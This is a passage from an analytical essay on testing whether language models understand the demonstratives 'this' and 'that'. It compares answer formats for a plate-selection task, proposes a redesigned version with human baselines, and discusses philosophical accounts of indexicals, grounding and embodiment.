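| A large model judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A small model matches the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |

In the yes-or-no row, the model got about 50% of the questions right, compared with about 52% by answer matching. But agreement between the two methods was low, which means the model was often right about different questions. Two formats can therefore give similar averages without measuring the same thing.

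The comparison favors answer matching because every method was judged by whether it correctly identified which free answers were right. Multiple choice was bound to agree less well, since it doesn't look at the free answer. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests, but they object that people mostly use models to write answers, which it measures poorly. The same objection applies to demonstratives, since someone who tells a household robot to fetch "that cup" doesn't give it four numbered options.

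The main drawback of open answers is that many questions only make sense with their options. After removing these, Chandak and colleagues had less than half of the original questions left. Answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because models wrote more when they had a list of options. This was partly because they often solved the problem first and then tried to fit their result to an option. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

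That last problem would come up in the plate task, because "probably the far one, but it could be the middle one" is a reasonable reply to "Which plate did Ava mean?" The grader needs a category for such replies besides right and wrong. Otherwise the grading is easy because the answers are only a few words long. A person could sort several hundred into "near Ava", "near Irie", "middle" and "unclear" in an afternoon.

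### When the format hides an ability

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Open answers carry this risk, and Hu and Frank class them as more demanding than a forced choice. One of their problems says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. In the demanding version, the model has to write the answer, while in the easier one the researchers check whether it gives "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". The easier version doesn't list the options, so the model can't favour one because of its position. Models did worse in the demanding version, as they did in the grammar test.

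The same problem arises when researchers ask a model about language instead of observing how it uses language. Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that the probabilities a model assigns to words directly reflect what it has learned, while answering a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?" also requires understanding the question. According to Hu and Frank, the 2023 study found similar results with three wordings of the question, in English and in Chinese.

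This seems to conflict with the table above, where choosing the most probable option agreed with the free answers hardly better than chance. But Hu and Frank want to know what a model has learned, whereas Chandak and colleagues want to know what it will write. The type of question matters too. A model usually needs to write out several steps before it can solve a hard mathematics problem, so a probability measured before those steps leaves out the reasoning that they contribute. It doesn't need such steps to prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied".

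A model should be able to choose the demonstrative "this" for a nearby cup without writing out any steps, but it might need them to work out which plates are left. Probabilities are therefore better suited to testing whether a model connects "this" with near things than to replacing the whole plate task.

For example, a researcher could describe a cup beside Ava, begin a sentence in which she asks for it, and compare the probabilities of "this" and "that" as the next word. One of the two may be more common in such sentences wherever the cup is. To cancel that out, the researcher can repeat the measurement with the cup at the far end and compute

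log [P(this | near) / P(that | near)] − log [P(this | far) / P(that | far)].

A positive result means that moving the cup closer makes "this" more likely relative to "that". If the result stays positive when Irie is the speaker and "near" means near her, the model also takes the speaker's position into account. Watanabe and colleagues compared probabilities in a similar way, but with pictures, so their models also had to judge the distance.

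The drawback of using probabilities is that some models don't provide them. Zhu and colleagues needed probabilities for their ratings and used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide them in September 2025. A researcher who can't get probabilities can still make the task less demanding by asking about one step at a time, as Dong and colleagues did when they asked whether an object was close to the speaker.

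### People need the same test

Changing the format can also change people's answers. For Winoground, people saw one picture and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. For one item, all ten people accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would have scored much higher if they had seen both pictures and both captions together. So each new format of the plate task needs new human answers, from people who get the same instructions as the models.

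The results should also show how many people follow each pattern. The published percentages could mean that a third of English speakers always answered from their own side, or that everyone did so occasionally. A model that always answered that way would match many speakers in the first case and none in the second. Running a model ten times doesn't produce variation comparable to the differences between people, because it is more like asking one person the same question ten times.

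Reference games are a less artificial way to compare people with models. In these games, a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener has to pick it out. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as well as multiple choice, which it lists as a common way to test whether models interpret an utterance correctly. A person or a model could play either role, but when the listener picks the wrong object, it can be hard to tell which player was at fault.

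### The plate task, redesigned

In the original task, the answerer plays Ava and chooses one of three plates. Option 1 is the plate near Ava, option 2 is the one near Irie, and option 3 is the one in the middle.

| Answerer | Ava's "this" | Ava's "that" | Irie's "this" | Irie's "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets correctly | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Always answers from their own side | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
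| Always chooses option 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes "that" to mean the middle plate | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Interprets correctly but gives one answer | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

When Ava is speaking, someone who answers from their own side gives the same answers as someone who interprets correctly. Someone who takes "that" to mean the middle plate is right whenever the word is "this". Both average 50%, as does someone who guesses at random, even though their problems are different. The researcher can tell the three apart by looking at the pattern of answers across all four versions as well as the average.

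Even then, some other interpretations and strategies produce the same answers. A person might say "3" every time because they give only one answer and the middle plate always remains, because they don't know which end plate is gone, or because they think "this" and "that" each cover both ends. A person who chooses option 4 every time may want to cover everything with one number or may be choosing it by default.

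Four kinds of question would separate them, each asked in a new conversation:

1. "Which plate did the speaker mean?", with an open answer.
2. "Is this plate still on the table?", asked about each plate by its location.
3. The original question, with permission to list several plates.
4. The same as the third, but with the plate named outright, as in "Eat the plate of fruit near Ava".

The next table shows the expected answers when Irie says "Eat that plate of fruit", which should remove the plate near Ava. It omits the third question because being allowed to list several answers changes the predictions only for people who thought they had to give one.

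| Answerer | Which plate was meant? | Still there: near Ava, near Irie, middle? | Plate near Ava named outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets correctly | near Ava | no, yes, yes | 2 and 3 |
| Answers from their own side | near Irie | yes, no, yes | 2 and 3 |
| Chooses option 4 by default | no prediction | no prediction | 4 |
| Chooses option 4 only when unsure | unclear or varying | varying | 2 and 3 |
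| Takes "that" to mean the middle plate | middle | yes, yes, no | 2 and 3 |
| Interprets correctly but gives one answer | near Ava | no, yes, yes | 2 or 3 |

Naming the plate leaves nothing to be unsure about, so it separates a default from a hedge. The yes-or-no questions show whether someone who gives a single number knows about the other plate. The open question separates choosing the wrong referent from making a mistake in working out what is left. It has no option 4, so it can also show whether a model that always chooses that option understood the word. For this reason, the table gives no predicted answer for that model on the open question.

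A simpler change would be to remove the middle plate. Only one plate would then be left uneaten each time, so naming one plate would be a complete answer, and "that plate" would almost certainly mean the far one. But random guessing would be right half the time, and someone who named the eaten plate by mistake would give the same answer as someone who confused "this" with "that". Distinguishing these errors would still require the open question.

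Whichever version researchers use, they need more scenes. With five scenes and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error (the typical error due to the choice of scenes) is about 22 percentage points. With 100 scenes it is 5 points. A hundred scenes in four versions make 400 instructions, which would take 7 to 20 hours to write at the pace Gardner and colleagues report for most of their tests. Each instruction needs six questions, counting one yes-or-no question per plate, so a model would answer 2,400 questions, or 4,800 if the two questions with a list are asked with every rotation of that list. The questions are short, so the cost would be small.

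Testing people would be the most expensive part. Someone who has just been asked which plate Ava meant may read the next question differently, so each of the four kinds of question needs its own group. With 40 people per group, as in the original study, that is 160 people per language. If each person answers 20 questions, a group produces 800 answers, only two for each of the 400 instructions. It would be better to give people only ten of the scenes, which would yield 20 answers for each version of a scene, or fewer for the yes-or-no questions, and to use the other 90 scenes only for the models.

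## What would count as understanding a demonstrative?

A model that passed the redesigned plate task could pick out the plate near Irie from Ava's words "that plate". Some philosophers would say it understood the words, and others would say it had only connected words with other words. To decide between them, we need to know what there is to understand in a word like "that". Most philosophers start from a distinction drawn by David Kaplan.

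In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1977) distinguished two kinds of meaning. A word's *character* is the rule that determines what it refers to in a given context. Its *content* is what it contributes on one occasion, which for "that cup" is the cup itself. When Ana and Ben each ask for "that cup" across their table, the character is the same, but the content is the blue cup for Ana and the red cup for Ben. If Ben then calls the blue one "this cup", his words have the same content as Ana's but a different character. People learn the character once, when they learn the language, but they have to work out the content every time.

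The character of "I" is enough to find the referent, since "I" always refers to whoever is speaking. But according to Kaplan, "that" is incomplete without a demonstration and refers to whatever the speaker demonstrates, typically by pointing. A demonstration doesn't require a gesture, as when someone shouts "Stop that man" and only one man is running for the door.

Nobody points in the plate task, so on Kaplan's account the rule for "that" may not determine which of the three plates Ava means. Someone who knew the rule perfectly could reply that there isn't enough information to tell, but that was not one of the options.

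Philosophers still disagree about what fixes the referent, according to *Indexicals* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ("indexical" is philosophers' term for a deictic expression). Kaplan later decided that the speaker's intention matters and that pointing only makes it visible. His view doesn't help with Ava, because she is fictional and the text gives her no intention beyond her words. Howard Wettstein proposed that "that" refers to whatever a competent, attentive addressee would pick out from the cues the speaker seems to be relying on. Jeffrey King requires both the speaker's intention and a listener who could recognise it.

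Wettstein's account suits the plate task best, because it makes people's answers evidence of the right answer. In English, those answers indicate the far plate. But Chinese speakers were almost evenly divided over "nà", so on this account the Chinese question may have had no right answer, and a model that chose either end plate would not have misunderstood it.

### From a rule to an action

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argued that deictic words guide action in a way that descriptions can't. In one of his examples, a hiker gets lost in an area he has written a guidebook about. He knows that the Mt. Tallac trail leads out and is looking at it, but he sets off only when he comes to believe "this is the Mt. Tallac trail". Perry adds that two lost campers could agree on every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

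The options in the plate task are descriptions, such as "the one near Irie", so the answerer only has to turn "that plate" into a description. A waiter given the same instruction would also have to recognise which plate in front of him fitted the description, and Perry argues that no further description can replace that step.

Ruth Millikan disagreed in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), arguing that the relation between a deictic word and its referent often doesn't matter for action, and that the relations that do matter are often of another kind. To pick up a cup, for example, Ben needs its direction and distance from his hand, and neither "this cup" nor "that cup" gives him those. Perry still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some deictic words are essential in the sense he meant. On either view, a true description of an object is not enough for acting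 on it.

"Understanding a demonstrative" can therefore mean at least three abilities:

| Ability | At Ana and Ben's table | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | saying that "that" is for things away from the speaker | none of the tests described so far |
| Applying the rule to a described scene | working out from a text that Ana's "that cup" is the blue one | the plate task |
| Applying the rule to a scene one perceives or acts in | seeing the table, hearing Ana and handing over the blue cup | the picture tasks, in part |

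People often use "this" and "that" without being able to state the rule, which linguists still can't agree on. A language model may well be able to state a rule without being able to use the words, since it could repeat a definition from any dictionary. Kaplan thought that competent speakers know the rule explicitly or implicitly, so being able to state it isn't necessary for understanding, and repeating a definition isn't sufficient.

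The picture tasks test the last ability only in part, because some of them also describe the scene in words. Dong and colleagues told the models who the object was close to or belonged to. When they removed the picture from the task with "mine" and "yours", GPT-4o still got 70.3% right, so it could do much of this task from the text alone. With an unrelated picture, it got 26.6%, which is about chance. The results for demonstratives followed a similar pattern but were lower.

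Watanabe and colleagues came closer to testing perception, because their models had to judge from the image how far away the disk was. But no model in these studies had to reach for or fetch anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could use simulated three-dimensional environments where a model can handle objects.

### Can a model learn "that" from text?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and nothing else. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the argument, the learner looks up a string of characters and finds only more characters, never the things they stand for. Harnad was writing about older programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem could be solved. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly that language models cannot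 learn how forms relate to meanings from training on the form of language alone.

If this is right, a model trained only on text could learn that "this" goes with "near" and "that" with "far", and still be unable to tell which things in a room are near. It should fail when it has to connect the words with a scene it perceives. The argument predicts much less about the plate task, where the question and the answer are both in words, as everything in the dictionary is. Nothing in Harnad's example prevents the learner from connecting "that plate" with "the one near Irie". The low scores on this task therefore don't support his argument, just as a high score would not refute it.

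Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. On this view, someone who understands "this" can make the right inferences with it. If Ava calls a plate at one end of the table "this plate", then it is near her, and Irie would call it "that plate".

The plate task tests this view more directly than the others. A model that has the concepts should change its answer when the word or the speaker changes. In English, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did so when they named only one end of the table. Qwen3 Max rarely named only one end, and when it did, its answers were little better than guesses.

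However, relations among concepts can supply only the character. "That" is related to "far" and "speaker" in the same way on every occasion, so these relations alone can't determine which plate Ava means this time. They have to be combined with facts about the scene, which a text can provide only if someone has written them down.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a different account of how text can connect to the world. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that formed the same sentence, they would have said nothing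 about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the name. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

The text a language model learns from has the same history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, although it has never met him and may have false information about him. Mandelkern and Linzen find this plausible because models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to settle it.

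This argument works for names and for words like "elm", but only partly for demonstratives. A community hands down the character of "that", but no community has ever decided that "that plate" refers to the plate near Irie. The word's history could therefore give a model's "that" its ordinary English meaning, but it can't connect the word to a particular plate.

Intentions are also harder to set aside for demonstratives than for names. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because that would make him refer to Gödel. But many philosophers think that the referent of "that" does depend on what the speaker intends. That isn't enough to conclude that a model without intentions can't refer to anything by saying "that", because the same reasoning might rule out toddlers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection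 that young children use demonstratives but are unlikely to have the intentions that intention-based theories require.

The issue hardly matters for the plate task, because a character in the story says "that plate" and the model only has to work out what the character means. It would matter for a robot that said "I'll take that one" to the people around it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière locate the connection with the world inside the trained network. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that the referential sense is at issue. A model's internal state is grounded in this sense if it is connected in the right way with what it is about. They think some models, especially those fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers, meet this condition because of how their training is causally related to the world. They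 add that a model does not need pictures or a body for this, and that having them would not guarantee it.

On this view, a text-only model could represent nearness itself and not merely the word "near". But it would have to get the positions of Ava's plates from the question, because training can't supply them. The plates are also invented, so no internal state, in a model or a person, can have a causal connection with them. The plate task therefore can't test referential grounding.

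*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) contains a blunt reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière: what does referential grounding achieve if it isn't evidence of understanding? They had explicitly claimed only that grounding may be an important step towards understanding, not that models understand anything. Demonstratives illustrate why the two can be separate, since Ben's word "that" is as well connected to the world as anyone's, and he can still hand Ana the wrong cup.

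### Do the models fail because they have no body?

Wang and colleagues present the plate task as a test of embodied cognition, thinking that draws on having a body. They argue that "this" and "that" express how accessible an object is to the speaker. Texts rarely make this explicit, so models have little to learn it from. When the models did badly, the researchers concluded that the models had not acquired this kind of knowledge from text.

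But the plate task states where every plate is, so a model doesn't need a body to work out which one is near Ava. The lack of a body also can't explain the differences between the five models, since none of them has one. Their share of expected answers in English ranged from 5.5% for Qwen3 Max to 48% for GPT-5.1. It could at most explain why no model scored above 48%, and the answer format is at least as likely an explanation.

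Models without bodies have been able to follow simple layouts in text for years. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) gave models written descriptions of walks through imaginary grids. In a short version, you find an apple, move up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape and then left, and the model is asked what you find. It has to work out that the last move leads back to the apple. On a three-by-three grid with eight moves, GPT-4 was right 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the objects passed on the walk.

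GPT-4's ability was uneven. It did worse than guessing on a hexagonal grid, as the older GPT-3.5 did on every shape. Yamada and colleagues suggest that square grids were easier because the training data contain many tables and directions for cities laid out in blocks. If so, the models' success depended on their training data, and more text about hexagons might have helped them as much as having a body.

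One defense of Wang and colleagues is that people imagine themselves at the table when they read the question and draw on their experience of reaching for things. People may well do this, but if models fail because they lack this experience, we would expect them to have trouble judging what is near. The vision-language models that Dong and colleagues tested judged nearness almost perfectly and still often chose the wrong demonstrative. Dong and colleagues nevertheless suspect that using these words well may require communicating with others in a physical environment. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't compare models with and without such experience.

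A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, offers better evidence that the lack of a body makes a difference. It found that language models without grounding recover the non-sensorimotor features of human concepts but not the sensorimotor ones, which involve perceiving and moving. This could affect demonstratives in ways the plate task doesn't measure, since its three plates are alike and reach plays no part in it. People tend to match "this" with things they can hold, and they use it for things farther away when they are holding a stick. A model that poorly captures what hands can do might not show the same patterns.

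A perfect score would be equally weak evidence about bodies or perception. It would show that a model can apply the rule to a description, but the same model might be unable to find the plate in a photograph or pick it up.

### Which mistakes are misunderstandings?

About 29% of English speakers' answers in the plate task differed from the expected ones. Nobody concludes that English speakers don't understand "this" and "that", so it may seem unfair to draw that conclusion about a model.

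Wang and colleagues seem to apply two standards. They credit both groups of speakers with a robust understanding of near and far because 97.13% of their answers combined the middle plate with one of the end plates. But that figure includes every answer with the wrong end plate. Someone who ignored the words and always answered "1 and 3" would meet this standard perfectly. GPT-5.1 never named the wrong end in English, yet they deny that it grasped the contrast.

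The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a fair comparison between people and machines has to put similar constraints on both. Dong and colleagues tried to be fair by instead giving each group the material that suited it. They left the written description of the scene out of the people's version because they thought it would burden memory. Nobody tested people on the models' version, so we don't know how much of the gap between people and GPT-4o is due to the materials.

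Dong and colleagues also found that people and the three larger models made the same kinds of mistakes in the same order of frequency. The most common was choosing the wrong demonstrative, followed by choosing the wrong pronoun or getting both wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the task itself is hard. If so, the larger models' mistakes with "this" and "that" are no more proof of misunderstanding than people's are, unless they follow a pattern that people's don't.

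Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's way of doing a task merely because people do it differently. A model might turn every scene into coordinates and compute which plate is farthest from the speaker. Hardly anyone does that, but that difference would be a strange reason to deny that the model understood "that plate".

So answering differently from people is not enough to show that a model misunderstands a demonstrative. The answers must follow from a wrong rule for the word. The German children who treated "dies" and "das" as the names of two balls clearly misunderstood the words, although in a consistent and quite intelligent way.

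Similarly, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to the Chinese "zhè" fit an interpretation from its own side of the table, whoever was speaking. If the children misunderstood "dies", then by the same standard Claude misunderstood "zhè" in those answers.

Other departures don't imply that a model has the wrong rule. The character of "that" allows it to refer to the middle plate, even if this choice is unusual. A model can also find the right referent and still give an incomplete answer. If it gets a question right on most occasions and wrong on a few, the wrong answers are probably slips, like those people make.

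The answer "All of the above" is harder to classify. It fails the task, but no rule for "that", right or wrong, would produce it.

There is one good reason to judge people more leniently than models. When Ben hands over the wrong cup, Ana assumes that he slipped, because he has been handing people the right cups for years. The models in these studies had no such record. They used "this" and "that" fluently in text, but in text the words mostly refer to something already mentioned, so their fluency is little evidence that they understand the words when they refer to plates on a table. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence against a model than against a person, and will remain so until someone has watched models deal with real objects for long enough to know what is normal for them.
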